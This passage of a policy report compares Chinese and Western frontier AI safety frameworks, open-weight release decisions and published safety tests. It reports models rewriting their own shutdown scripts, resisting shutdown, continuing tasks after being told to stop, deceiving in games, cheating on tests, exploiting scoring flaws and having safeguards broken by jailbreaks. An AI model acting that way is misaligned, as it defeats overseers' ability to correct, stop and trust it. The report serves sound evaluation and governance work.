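| Separate models that screen requests and answers | Only if the user keeps them | They help honest users and deter unskilled attackers |
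| Identity checks, usage limits and monitoring | No | Hosting platforms can restore some control over the copies they host |
| Watermarks and other ways to trace a model | Partly | People can remove them with some effort, but they make anonymous misuse harder |

Filtering training data has a lasting effect because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. This supports the TC260 framework's instruction to exclude weapons data from training, and that exclusion may be more valuable for open models than for closed ones. But filtering does not solve the retrieval problem that TC260 raised, and researchers still do not know which training material produces which capabilities.

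Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can try to leave out specialist papers on dangerous pathogens, but the skills needed to attack software overlap with those needed to write and repair it. GLM-5.3's cyber gains came after initial training, and Axios reports that Z.AI deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Giving it less of that practice would have been the nearest equivalent to filtering, but would also have made the model less useful to defenders.

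Once a model's weights are published, responsibility for its use is harder to preserve than technical safeguards. Restrictions on how people may use a model do not reliably carry over to modified copies, and Tse and colleagues do not settle who is accountable when someone adapts a model to cause harm. They recommend internal governance for the companies that modify, host and deploy models as well as for the original developer.

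### The release decision

The three zones become decisions about publishing weights.

- **Green:** publish the weights in full. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable for modified versions too, including ones that someone has deliberately retrained to cause harm.
- **Yellow:** restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or hosting the model while evaluation continues.
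- **Red:** suspend or postpone the release. If a published model later turns out to belong here, only the wider ecosystem can respond, because the developer cannot take the weights back.

The green-zone condition is the strictest part of the framework. It rules out the common argument that a model is safe to publish because it refuses harmful requests. The yellow zone is less clear because a staged release might end with full publication or stop at controlled access. Delay alone does not make a model safer, so a developer that moves from restricted access to full publication should explain what has changed.

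The red zone can also mean restrictions on development, but the framework's table of decisions for each zone covers only release. A developer worried about what a model might do inside the company would need to go back to the Shanghai framework for more detail.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of choosing a release channel. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. In a statement quoted in an article reposted by traeai, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and said selected security partners would evaluate the model first. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

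According to the framework, vetted partners got access first, wider access followed, and the weights were released last. But *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026) reported that all subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could use the model from launch day, and SiliconANGLE also found it available there before the weights were released. A possible explanation, from eWeek, is that Z.AI reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, who may therefore have been the first to get the full cyber capability but not the first to use the model.

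Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for a delay before. That is a real change in practice, although Wagner's employer later co-wrote the framework. In the same report, Baptista and Chen list the protections Z.AI said it had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights, while the screening and monitoring depend on whoever runs the model.

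Outside tests suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards did not hold up well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, so a reader might discount their conclusions about openness. But they also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In its earlier report on GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust.

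These results make it hard to see how GLM-5.3 could have met the framework's green-zone condition. If it was a yellow-zone model, Z.AI should explain why full publication was acceptable after two weeks. The model card gives capability scores but no safety-evaluation results or risk zone. Z.AI had also announced the timetable before it finished the evaluation, which would have made a bad result awkward to act on. IT之家 reports that the licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to others, so this condition would do little to stop a criminal group.

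The best evidence in Z.AI's favour is the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation, reported in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), that more than a month after the model's publication, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because attackers seldom disclose which model they used and, according to the framework itself, developers lose the ability to trace misuse.

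*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable models for security work and keep that requirement in place, whereas Z.AI's controls were temporary. The framework appeared nearly three months after the weights, so it cannot have guided the decision. GLM-5.3 is better evidence that a staged release is feasible than that two weeks is long enough.

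### Leaving out loss of control

The open-weight framework does not adapt the procedure for loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than proprietary release does. They promise to add an adaptation if such evidence appears.

There is a good case for this choice. A model may deceive its testers inside the company whether or not the company later publishes its weights. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's internal workings, which could help them detect deception. The omission is also limited, because the red zone in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework still refers to the loss-of-control red line, so a developer must still test for the risk.

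The case against starts from the framework's own principle that an irreversible decision calls for caution before the evidence is complete. The framework applies this principle to misuse. After publication, the developer cannot shut down every copy, and users can remove any training that made the model accept human control. A model that tried to copy itself to other machines would not need to steal its weights, because they would already be public.

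The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 cheated and violated instructions in tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models do this too, so the finding does not show that openness makes it worse. But Tse and colleagues list a model's ability to game monitoring among the flaws that can spread from an open model to everything built on it. They classify this as an accident risk, though it could equally be classed as loss of control.

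The statement about the evidence is fair on balance, but it is a poor reason to skip the analysis. A developer should run its loss-of-control tests on modified copies as well as on the original, since it already makes those copies to test for misuse.

### Leaving out numbers

The framework says that thresholds should be lower for open models, but it doesn't specify how much lower or give a score at which a developer should withhold weights.

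Fixed numerical thresholds would have drawbacks, because models improve so quickly that a demanding benchmark can become easy within a year, and developers may train for whichever test decides a release. A cyber threshold should also change as defences improve, which is the reason for including resilience. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that without reliable measurements some judgements may be wrong, and that an open model released under a badly set threshold spreads around the world (CNAS, 2026).

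Leaving thresholds entirely to judgement is risky because two developers could both claim to have lowered theirs, one by half and the other by 1%, and an auditor could not fault either. A workable compromise would be for each developer to publish its own thresholds before testing. If Larch sets its yellow-line trigger at 50 hacking exercises for a closed model, it could set the trigger at 30 for an open one and explain the difference. Critics might reject the 30, but they could still check the release against it.

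### Is there a Western equivalent?

Western company safety frameworks leave a gap that this kind of guidance could fill. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the usual components of 12 such frameworks include preventing unauthorised access to the weights and controlling how users access the model. These measures help little once anyone can download the weights. According to The Next Web, the US government's new voluntary framework for frontier models did not cover open models as of July 2026.

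Tse and colleagues turned scattered research into a procedure that a developer can follow from the first risk assessment to the release decision. That is a fairer account of their contribution than their own claim to provide the first comprehensive, evidence-based foundation for managing the tension between openness and safety. The ideas themselves are less new: *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposed a tiered approach to open release, based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context, nine months earlier than their framework. Much of the evidence that Tse and colleagues use also comes from Western research, including OpenAI's work on worst-case modification, a survey of safeguards by Britain's AI Security Institute and the Partnership on AI's guidance on who is responsible for what.

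That is still useful, and an assessor of an open-weight release could reasonably start with this document before turning to a typical Western company framework. The assessor can use it to ask whether the developer tested a maliciously modified copy, which safeguards will still work on someone else's computer, and whether the remaining risk would be acceptable if none of them did. A developer that cannot answer these questions has not followed the framework, though it could answer them all and still have set its thresholds too high.

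## Checking for use: published tests and company disclosures

A document is better evidence of good practice if developers follow it. Most of the public evidence that developers use the Chinese frameworks comes from safety tests, and the strength of that evidence depends on who ran the test. An outside laboratory can test a company's model even if nobody at the company has read the framework. A developer that tests its own model for severe risks has followed at least one practice in the frameworks, though perhaps for other reasons. The best evidence would be a developer delaying or changing a release because of a test result.

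Chinese laboratories and foreign governments have tested many Chinese models for severe risks. Developers publish far less about their own testing, and there is almost no public evidence that a test result has changed a release.

### Eighteen models in July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab was the first to apply its own framework. It tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Six came from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek and the other ten from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The lab chose small and large models, open and closed models, and successive versions from the same family. It also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, to see whether reasoning brought particular risks.

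Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication and for deception, but most models stayed in the green zone for both.

| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 | What the February 2026 update added |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Green for all models | More complex attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow could not be ruled out for most | Nothing |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most | Tests of ten newer models |
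| Strategic deception and scheming | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | A test of how bad training data spreads dishonesty |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Green for all models | Tests of agents that alter their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | A scenario in which the agent faces repeated termination |
| Collusion | None assigned | Nothing |

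These zones are now too old to cite for a current model. The 2025 results already showed a worrying trend, with newer models scoring lower on safety than older ones for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

### The update of February 2026

In February 2026 Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5 of the technical report. (The framework has no version 1.5.) This time the lab tested 13 models. Eight were Chinese: two each from Alibaba and ByteDance, and one each from Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent. None were from DeepSeek, although the text introducing the models still lists it among the families covered, apparently a leftover from the first edition.

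For cyber offence, the laboratory tested separately how well models help a human attacker and how well they carry out attacks alone. It measured help for human attackers with capture-the-flag exercises in an isolated Linux environment. Models quickly solved the easy and medium exercises but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. To test autonomous attacks, the laboratory added 17 scenarios to the PACEbench benchmark, which now has 32 environments.

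Models became dishonest even on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of the training examples were bad. A company that retrains an open model could therefore make it less honest by accident. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only marginally.

The laboratory also studied agents that build up their own memories and tools as they work. Some learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, or reused unsafe tools. Telling them to be careful gave only superficial protection. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, interacting with other agents did not seem to make agents less safe.

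Newer reasoning models were much better at changing opinions than earlier generations. The laboratory developed a training method that reduced shifts in opinion by up to 62.36% without harming general ability. However, the experiments had models persuade other models, and the training appears to make a model harder to persuade. It would do little to protect a person talking to a persuasive model.

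The omissions limit how an assessor can use the update. Version 1.5 does not revisit biological and chemical risks, which the 2025 tests had left unresolved. The laboratory also did not update the collusion tests, even though teams of agents had become much more common. The 2025 summary table gave a risk zone for every experiment except the one on collusion, while the 2026 table describes the experiments without giving zones. A developer could use the new tests but would have to decide which results should trigger which safeguards.

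Neither edition covers a model that Shanghai AI Laboratory built. The two reports show that the framework's tests are workable and that people other than a model's developer can run them, but not how the laboratory would treat a bad result for a model it wanted to release.

### A broader benchmark from Beijing

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was also published in February 2026 but takes a different approach. It divides AI safety into 20 "pillars" and 94 finer dimensions, with the pillars grouped into three layers. Fundamental safety covers familiar problems such as privacy, illegal use and hateful content, and technical ones such as whether people can interrupt a model. Extended safety covers robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks. The industrial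 layer covers eight sectors, including healthcare and finance.

The tests covered 22 models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and were repeated with five kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Nearly all the models did well on the fundamental and industrial layers, but they did much worse on tests involving agents, science, robots, social behaviour and existential risks. Some agents kept pursuing a goal after a human told them to stop. Models could reveal restricted knowledge when asked ordinary scientific questions, and they bluffed and deceived in strategic games without being told to.

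Anthropic's Claude models came out safest, with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's close behind. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long chains of reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures. Jailbreaks changed the ranking considerably. Meta's Llama models looked robust to direct requests, but their failure rate rose several-fold under jailbreak attacks, and in some cases by orders of magnitude.

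This is useful evidence about where current safeguards are weak, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because the main result is a relative ranking. The safest of the 18 models could still be too dangerous, or all of them could be harmless if none were very capable. Tong and colleagues have released the benchmark publicly, so a developer could run it on its own model and set an absolute threshold, which it would have to justify itself.

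According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank acknowledged loss of control over very advanced AI as a risk, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

### Monitoring the trend

Results from a single round of tests soon go out of date, so Concordia AI set up its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and tracked models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, but not persuasion, which is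 a red-line domain in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework.

The platform combines benchmark scores with red-teaming. Its main advantage is that the same organisation keeps measuring the same things. Developers' own assessments are hard to compare with one another, and one-off outside tests cannot show a trend.

Wagner and Lindblad (2026) report in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026, while safety on loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in July. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen several-fold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Because the rise was reported so soon after the new version launched, anyone citing it should check how much of it comes from a change in method.

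A developer could use the platform as an early warning that a whole class of models has become more dangerous. The platform provides little evidence about whether that developer follows any framework, since Concordia AI can test a model without the developer's help.

### What government testers found

The most detailed government test of a Chinese model is of Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

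The testers first used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

They then had it attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

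| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had managed six and seven out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that the model succeeded at all. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Five months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory had found that models failed at cyber tasks needing long planning. The tests differ, but the contrast illustrates how quickly a green result can become outdated.

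The simulated network was in some ways easier to attack than a real one. Nobody defended it, setting off alarms had no consequences, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. But the test may also understate the danger. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their usual evaluations. They also published before the planned release of the weights, so they presumably could not retrain a copy of the model, a step the open-weight framework would require. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work.

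The US centre has also tested several Chinese models on its own. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the centre found the model about eight months behind the leading American models overall, but the most capable Chinese model it had tested. In an earlier round, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable to jailbreaks and to hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent's task.

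That is a much harsher assessment of DeepSeek than the Beijing ranking. The two teams tested different versions with different attacks, so both could be right. But an assessor who read only one team's results would have the wrong level of confidence.

Some of what the US centre measures has no bearing on severe risks. CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This may matter to a customer, but it is not relevant to a safety case. The centre's parent department also has an obvious interest in the outcome, so the benchmark scores deserve more weight than the commentary around them. When the earlier DeepSeek results came out, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in NIST's announcement that they showed that "American AI dominates".

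### How little developers publish

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has made the broadest count of safety disclosures. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models (3.6%), and nine (1.1%) had one by launch day. They found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

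The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. An average of 95 releases per company must include many minor variants and old, weak models, which don't all need a bioweapons test. Counting only flagship models would be fairer. Companies may also test in private. But a "safety result" could be a score for offensive language, so even the 31 may include few tests for severe risks.

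Keeping results private does not by itself break any of the Chinese guidance. TC260 1.0 recommends that developers test regularly and write a detailed report, and the AIIA commitments call for red-teaming before release, but neither requires publication. A company could therefore appear among the 813 whether it followed both perfectly or ignored them.

The nine launch-day results are therefore more informative than the 31, because someone deciding whether to adopt or host a model needs the result before starting. A report published months later can still help with the next version.

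### What an outside panel made of three companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies rather than models. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence and survey answers on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded nine companies, three of them Chinese, from A+ to F.

| Domain | Z.AI | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
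|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− |
| **Overall** | **D−** | **D−** | **F** |

None of the three had published a safety framework. DeepSeek fell from a D in the previous edition, and Z.AI fell from a D to a D−. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and Mistral came last, so nationality alone does not explain the low grades. The best overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

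All three Chinese companies received failing grades in risk assessment, the domain that matters most here because it covers tests a company has carried out, such as dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing before release.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership, so the companies got some credit for the rules that apply to them. But the institute also describes leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI. On this view, complying with state guidance is only a starting point, which is roughly how British regulators treat good practice for novel hazards.

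The grades have limits. The reviewers chose their own weights, so the gap between Z.AI's score (0.88) and Alibaba's (0.87) is not meaningful. Z.AI was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, which probably helped it on questions that public documents do not answer. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, leads the institute behind *ForesightSafety Bench*, so the two sources are not fully independent. Evidence collection ended before the latest models from DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot came out.

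### Six companies compared

The index leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent, for which the record is thinner.

| Company | Own safety framework | Other evidence | Outside tests for severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | Commissioned an assessment, published in November 2026 | Shanghai AI Lab (2025); CAISI; Concordia AI |
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | More open than its peers about misaligned behaviour | Shanghai AI Lab (2025 and 2026) |
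| Z.AI | None by June 2026 | Answered the index survey; no safety results in GLM-5.3's model card | Shanghai AI Lab (2026); Concordia AI |
| Moonshot | Not rated | Has not signed the AIIA commitments | Shanghai AI Lab (2026); UK AISI / CAISI |
| MiniMax | None by November 2025 | Signed the AIIA and Seoul commitments | Shanghai AI Lab (2026) |
| Tencent | Not rated | Has a governance body and security tools | Shanghai AI Lab (2026) |

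Outsiders have tested at least one model from every company in the table, but they would do that whether or not the company followed any guidance. Only the second column depends on the company. Z.AI helped write the open-weight framework of November 2026, after the index's evidence cutoff. That document advises developers in general and contains no thresholds that Z.AI has promised to apply to its own models, so it should not count as the company's safety framework.

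The disclosures to CAICT under the AIIA commitments do not fill the gap. CAICT does not name the 18 participating companies in its study, so an assessor has to look up each one on the disclosure website. The examples that CAICT does attribute to companies mostly concern ordinary security. Tencent, for instance, has a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI component for known vulnerabilities. This is a good precaution against hackers, but it does not test whether Tencent's models could help someone develop a biological weapon.

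CAICT's discussion of loss of control also relies heavily on foreign tests of foreign models. Its example of a model resisting shutdown is OpenAI's o3, which did so in 7 of 100 trials run by the American group Palisade Research. By the end of the year, a Chinese developer had paid for a comparable test of its own model.

### DeepSeek pays for an assessment

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813. The result is the closest any of the six companies has come to publishing a full set of severe-risk results for its own model. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. The tests covered the model with and without guardrails (additional protections around the model) and compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's own previous version.

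The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. But it beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It was worse than its predecessor at covert manipulation because people could spot its attempts more easily. It had become much less likely to argue for harmful positions, though it was still clearly more likely to do so than the other models.

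The result that attracted most attention was that the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. TC260 3.0 had described this behaviour in September, based on industry reports, and the assessment shows that a Chinese developer's own model can do it too. As Concordia AI warns, the model often recognised that it was in a test, so neither figure predicts what it would do in real use. The results are still a good reason to doubt one-click shutdown controls.

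Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. This benefit is substantial, but users get it only when their version includes the guardrails, so the results without guardrails deserve more weight when assessing an open release.

These results may still be too favourable. Concordia AI tested the model through DeepSeek's interface, without access to its internal workings. It did not retrain a copy to find out how dangerous someone could make the model, although the open-weight framework that Concordia AI co-wrote recommends doing so. The assessment's summary does not assign the model to a risk zone. The assessment gives a developer most of what it would need to decide on a zone under the Shanghai framework, but DeepSeek has not published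 a decision.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had already reported similar findings from a Chinese AI-safety group in October. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions, but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. An assessor should check that the findings came from a separate set of tests before counting them as a second confirmation.

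The assessment makes DeepSeek's F in the index look somewhat out of date, but it might not raise the grade for testing before deployment. DeepSeek released the model on 13 August, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026), and the assessment came out about 15 weeks later, in late November.

### Has a test result changed a release?

The assessment was published 15 weeks after the model's release, too late to inform anyone's decision to adopt it at launch. DeepSeek may have seen early results or run its own tests beforehand, but no public record shows that either affected the release. The model was safer than its predecessor from April, so DeepSeek had evidently done some safety work in between, but no one can tell from the better scores whether a test prompted that work.

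Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the best Chinese example of a developer delaying publication for safety reasons. But the company set the two-week timetable before it had finished the evaluation, so it delayed because it expected risk, not because of an evaluation result.

Moonshot had four days to respond to the joint British and American findings before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights. In the tests, the model carried out an autonomous attack on a whole network, and its safeguards did not prevent exploit development. Moonshot has since published the weights. In late October, Wagner and Lindblad reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. This could have been a response to the tests, but the order of events is the only evidence for that. New restrictions on Moonshot's own service would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

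Western companies have a mixed record by comparison. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which is a fairly clear case of measured capability changing a release. But the Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Outsiders could notice this retreat because the companies had published frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published any thresholds, so outsiders could not have noticed if either company had weakened one.

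Chinese companies may well have delayed models privately. A developer has little reason to announce that its new model was too dangerous to release, and outsiders can't distinguish a quiet safety delay from an engineering delay. An auditor with access to internal records could determine whether this happened by comparing the dates when the company set its threshold, got the test result and decided on release. DeepSeek is the obvious company to start with because it now has a published figure of 40% for shutdown interference. If it sets a limit for that figure before testing its next model, and withholds the model when the result exceeds the limit, there will be a documented case of a Chinese developer using a threshold as intended in the Shanghai framework.

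## Testing specificity against Western sources

DeepSeek's figure of 40% for shutdown interference would be more useful if a published standard set a maximum acceptable rate. The Chinese frameworks either leave that limit to the developer or do not require one. This is a serious fault only if other documents do better, so an assessor needs to apply the same test to the main Western sources.

### Five questions

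A requirement is easy to check when its wording answers five questions.

- **Party:** who has to act?
- **Trigger:** which event or test result brings the duty into force?
- **Action:** what do they have to do?
- **Measure:** how can an outsider tell whether they have done enough?
- **Consequence:** what follows if they have not?

A hospital's rule for its backup generator might answer all five questions. The chief engineer tests the generator every month, and it must reach full power within ten seconds. If it fails, surgeons postpone planned operations until it passes. If the rule set no time limit, the engineer could pass a generator that takes a minute. A failed test would lead only to a logbook entry if surgeons didn't have to postpone operations.

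This section compares what each source below requires a company to do before it offers a new model through an online service, if the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. A source gets a "yes" for each question its wording settles, a "partly" if it leaves the developer to define an important word or number, and a "no" if it contains no answer.

### The Western texts

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the firmest legal backing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the EU's AI Act puts legal obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and that signing the Code is one way to show that they comply. A signatory must write its own safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. One measure in the Code's safety and security chapter, quoted by METR, an American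 group that evaluates AI models, requires the framework to define risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not reached.

The Code does not supply the tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a signatory might write. Its biological and chemical tier covers models that make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Before release, the developer would check the identity of users who want the advanced capabilities, monitor for misuse, train the model to refuse, and filter its inputs and outputs. It would also verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming could not find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that generally gets past the safeguards, and it would not publish the weights. METR warns that the Code prescribes none of these details and that the safeguards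 may not be sufficient.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve specific protections, including classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) at least as robust as its first ones. Since version 3.0, the company has separated its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the biological protections are among the commitments that hold whatever competitors do.

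OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Both frameworks set the biological threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices compared with the tools available in 2021.

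The two define severe harm differently, however. The governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone who cites "OpenAI's framework" therefore has to specify which document they mean, as with "Framework 2.0".

The Preparedness Framework may also change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting it after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

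The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new capability levels and stronger security standard, but found the governance section thin and the company still reliant on its own judgement. The table uses the wording of version 3.0, which sets the biological threshold at uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

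### One case, seven sources

| Source | Party | Trigger | Action | Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework (1.0) | Yes: model developers | No | Partly: "strictly" select training data to exclude weapons data | No | No |
| AIIA commitments (2024) | Yes: an appointed safety leader | Yes: any release or update | Partly: red-team, with no mention of weapons | No: "realistic" baselines, but no failing result | No |
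| Shanghai framework | Partly: risk committees and review boards | Partly: a yellow line, with the score left to the developer | Yes: check identities, restrict inputs and outputs, oversee use | Partly: remaining risk must be acceptable | Partly: suspend "development and/or deployment" (1.0) or restrict them (2.0) |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes: the signatory | Partly: tiers that "are measurable", written by the signatory | Partly: safeguards that the signatory chooses | Partly: risk must be acceptable | Yes: no release |
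| Anthropic (3.4) | Yes: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Partly: "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Yes: maintain a named set of protections | Partly: "a strong argument" | Partly: would "strongly consider pausing" |
| OpenAI | Yes: company leadership, with an advisory group | Partly: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Partly: a list of "potential safeguards" | Partly: risks "sufficiently minimized" | Yes: no deployment |
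| Google DeepMind (3.0) | Partly: a safety council | Partly: added harm "at severe scale" | Partly: measures it "may include" | Partly: "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" | Partly: conditions for halting, without a firm promise |

Some of these grades are debatable. TC260 gets its "yes" for the role-based guidelines in version 1.0, and the stage-based guidelines in later versions would probably get a "partly". An assessor should grade the current text before relying on this row. A generous grader might give the AIIA commitments a "partly" for their baselines, but no clause ties a baseline to a release.

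The "no" grades matter more than the number of "yes" grades, because where a part is missing an auditor has nothing to compare the developer's conduct with. Only the TC260 framework and the AIIA commitments have any "no" grades. Counting "yes" grades would put the AIIA commitments level with OpenAI, which can't be right because the commitments' testing duty need not cover pathogens. The Shanghai framework is much closer to the Western company frameworks than to the other two Chinese documents, so a simple contrast between Chinese and Western guidance would be misleading for this hazard.

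No source is rated "yes" for its measure. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial run by the company, 30% of novices complete a key laboratory task with the model's help and 20% with a search engine. The result would change nothing under TC260 1.0, because the instruction to filter training data applies whatever the trial finds. An AIIA signatory would not have needed to run the trial, though it should now tell the public about the risk.

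Under OpenAI's framework, the company would have to decide whether ten percentage points is "meaningful", and under Anthropic's, whether it is "significant". Under the Shanghai framework and the EU Code, the company would apply a threshold it should have set earlier. The EU Code has the advantage that the AI Office should already have that threshold on file, so the company could not quietly change it after seeing the result.

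### How outsiders score the company frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies, none of them Chinese, against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, Google DeepMind had 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

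Several of the criteria correspond closely to the five questions.

| Question | Closest criterion | Scores of the 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Party | A protocol for deciding whether to go ahead | 10 companies at 50% or more |
| Trigger | Numerical risk thresholds | 8 companies at 10% or less |
| Action | Safeguards against misuse | 10% to 40% |
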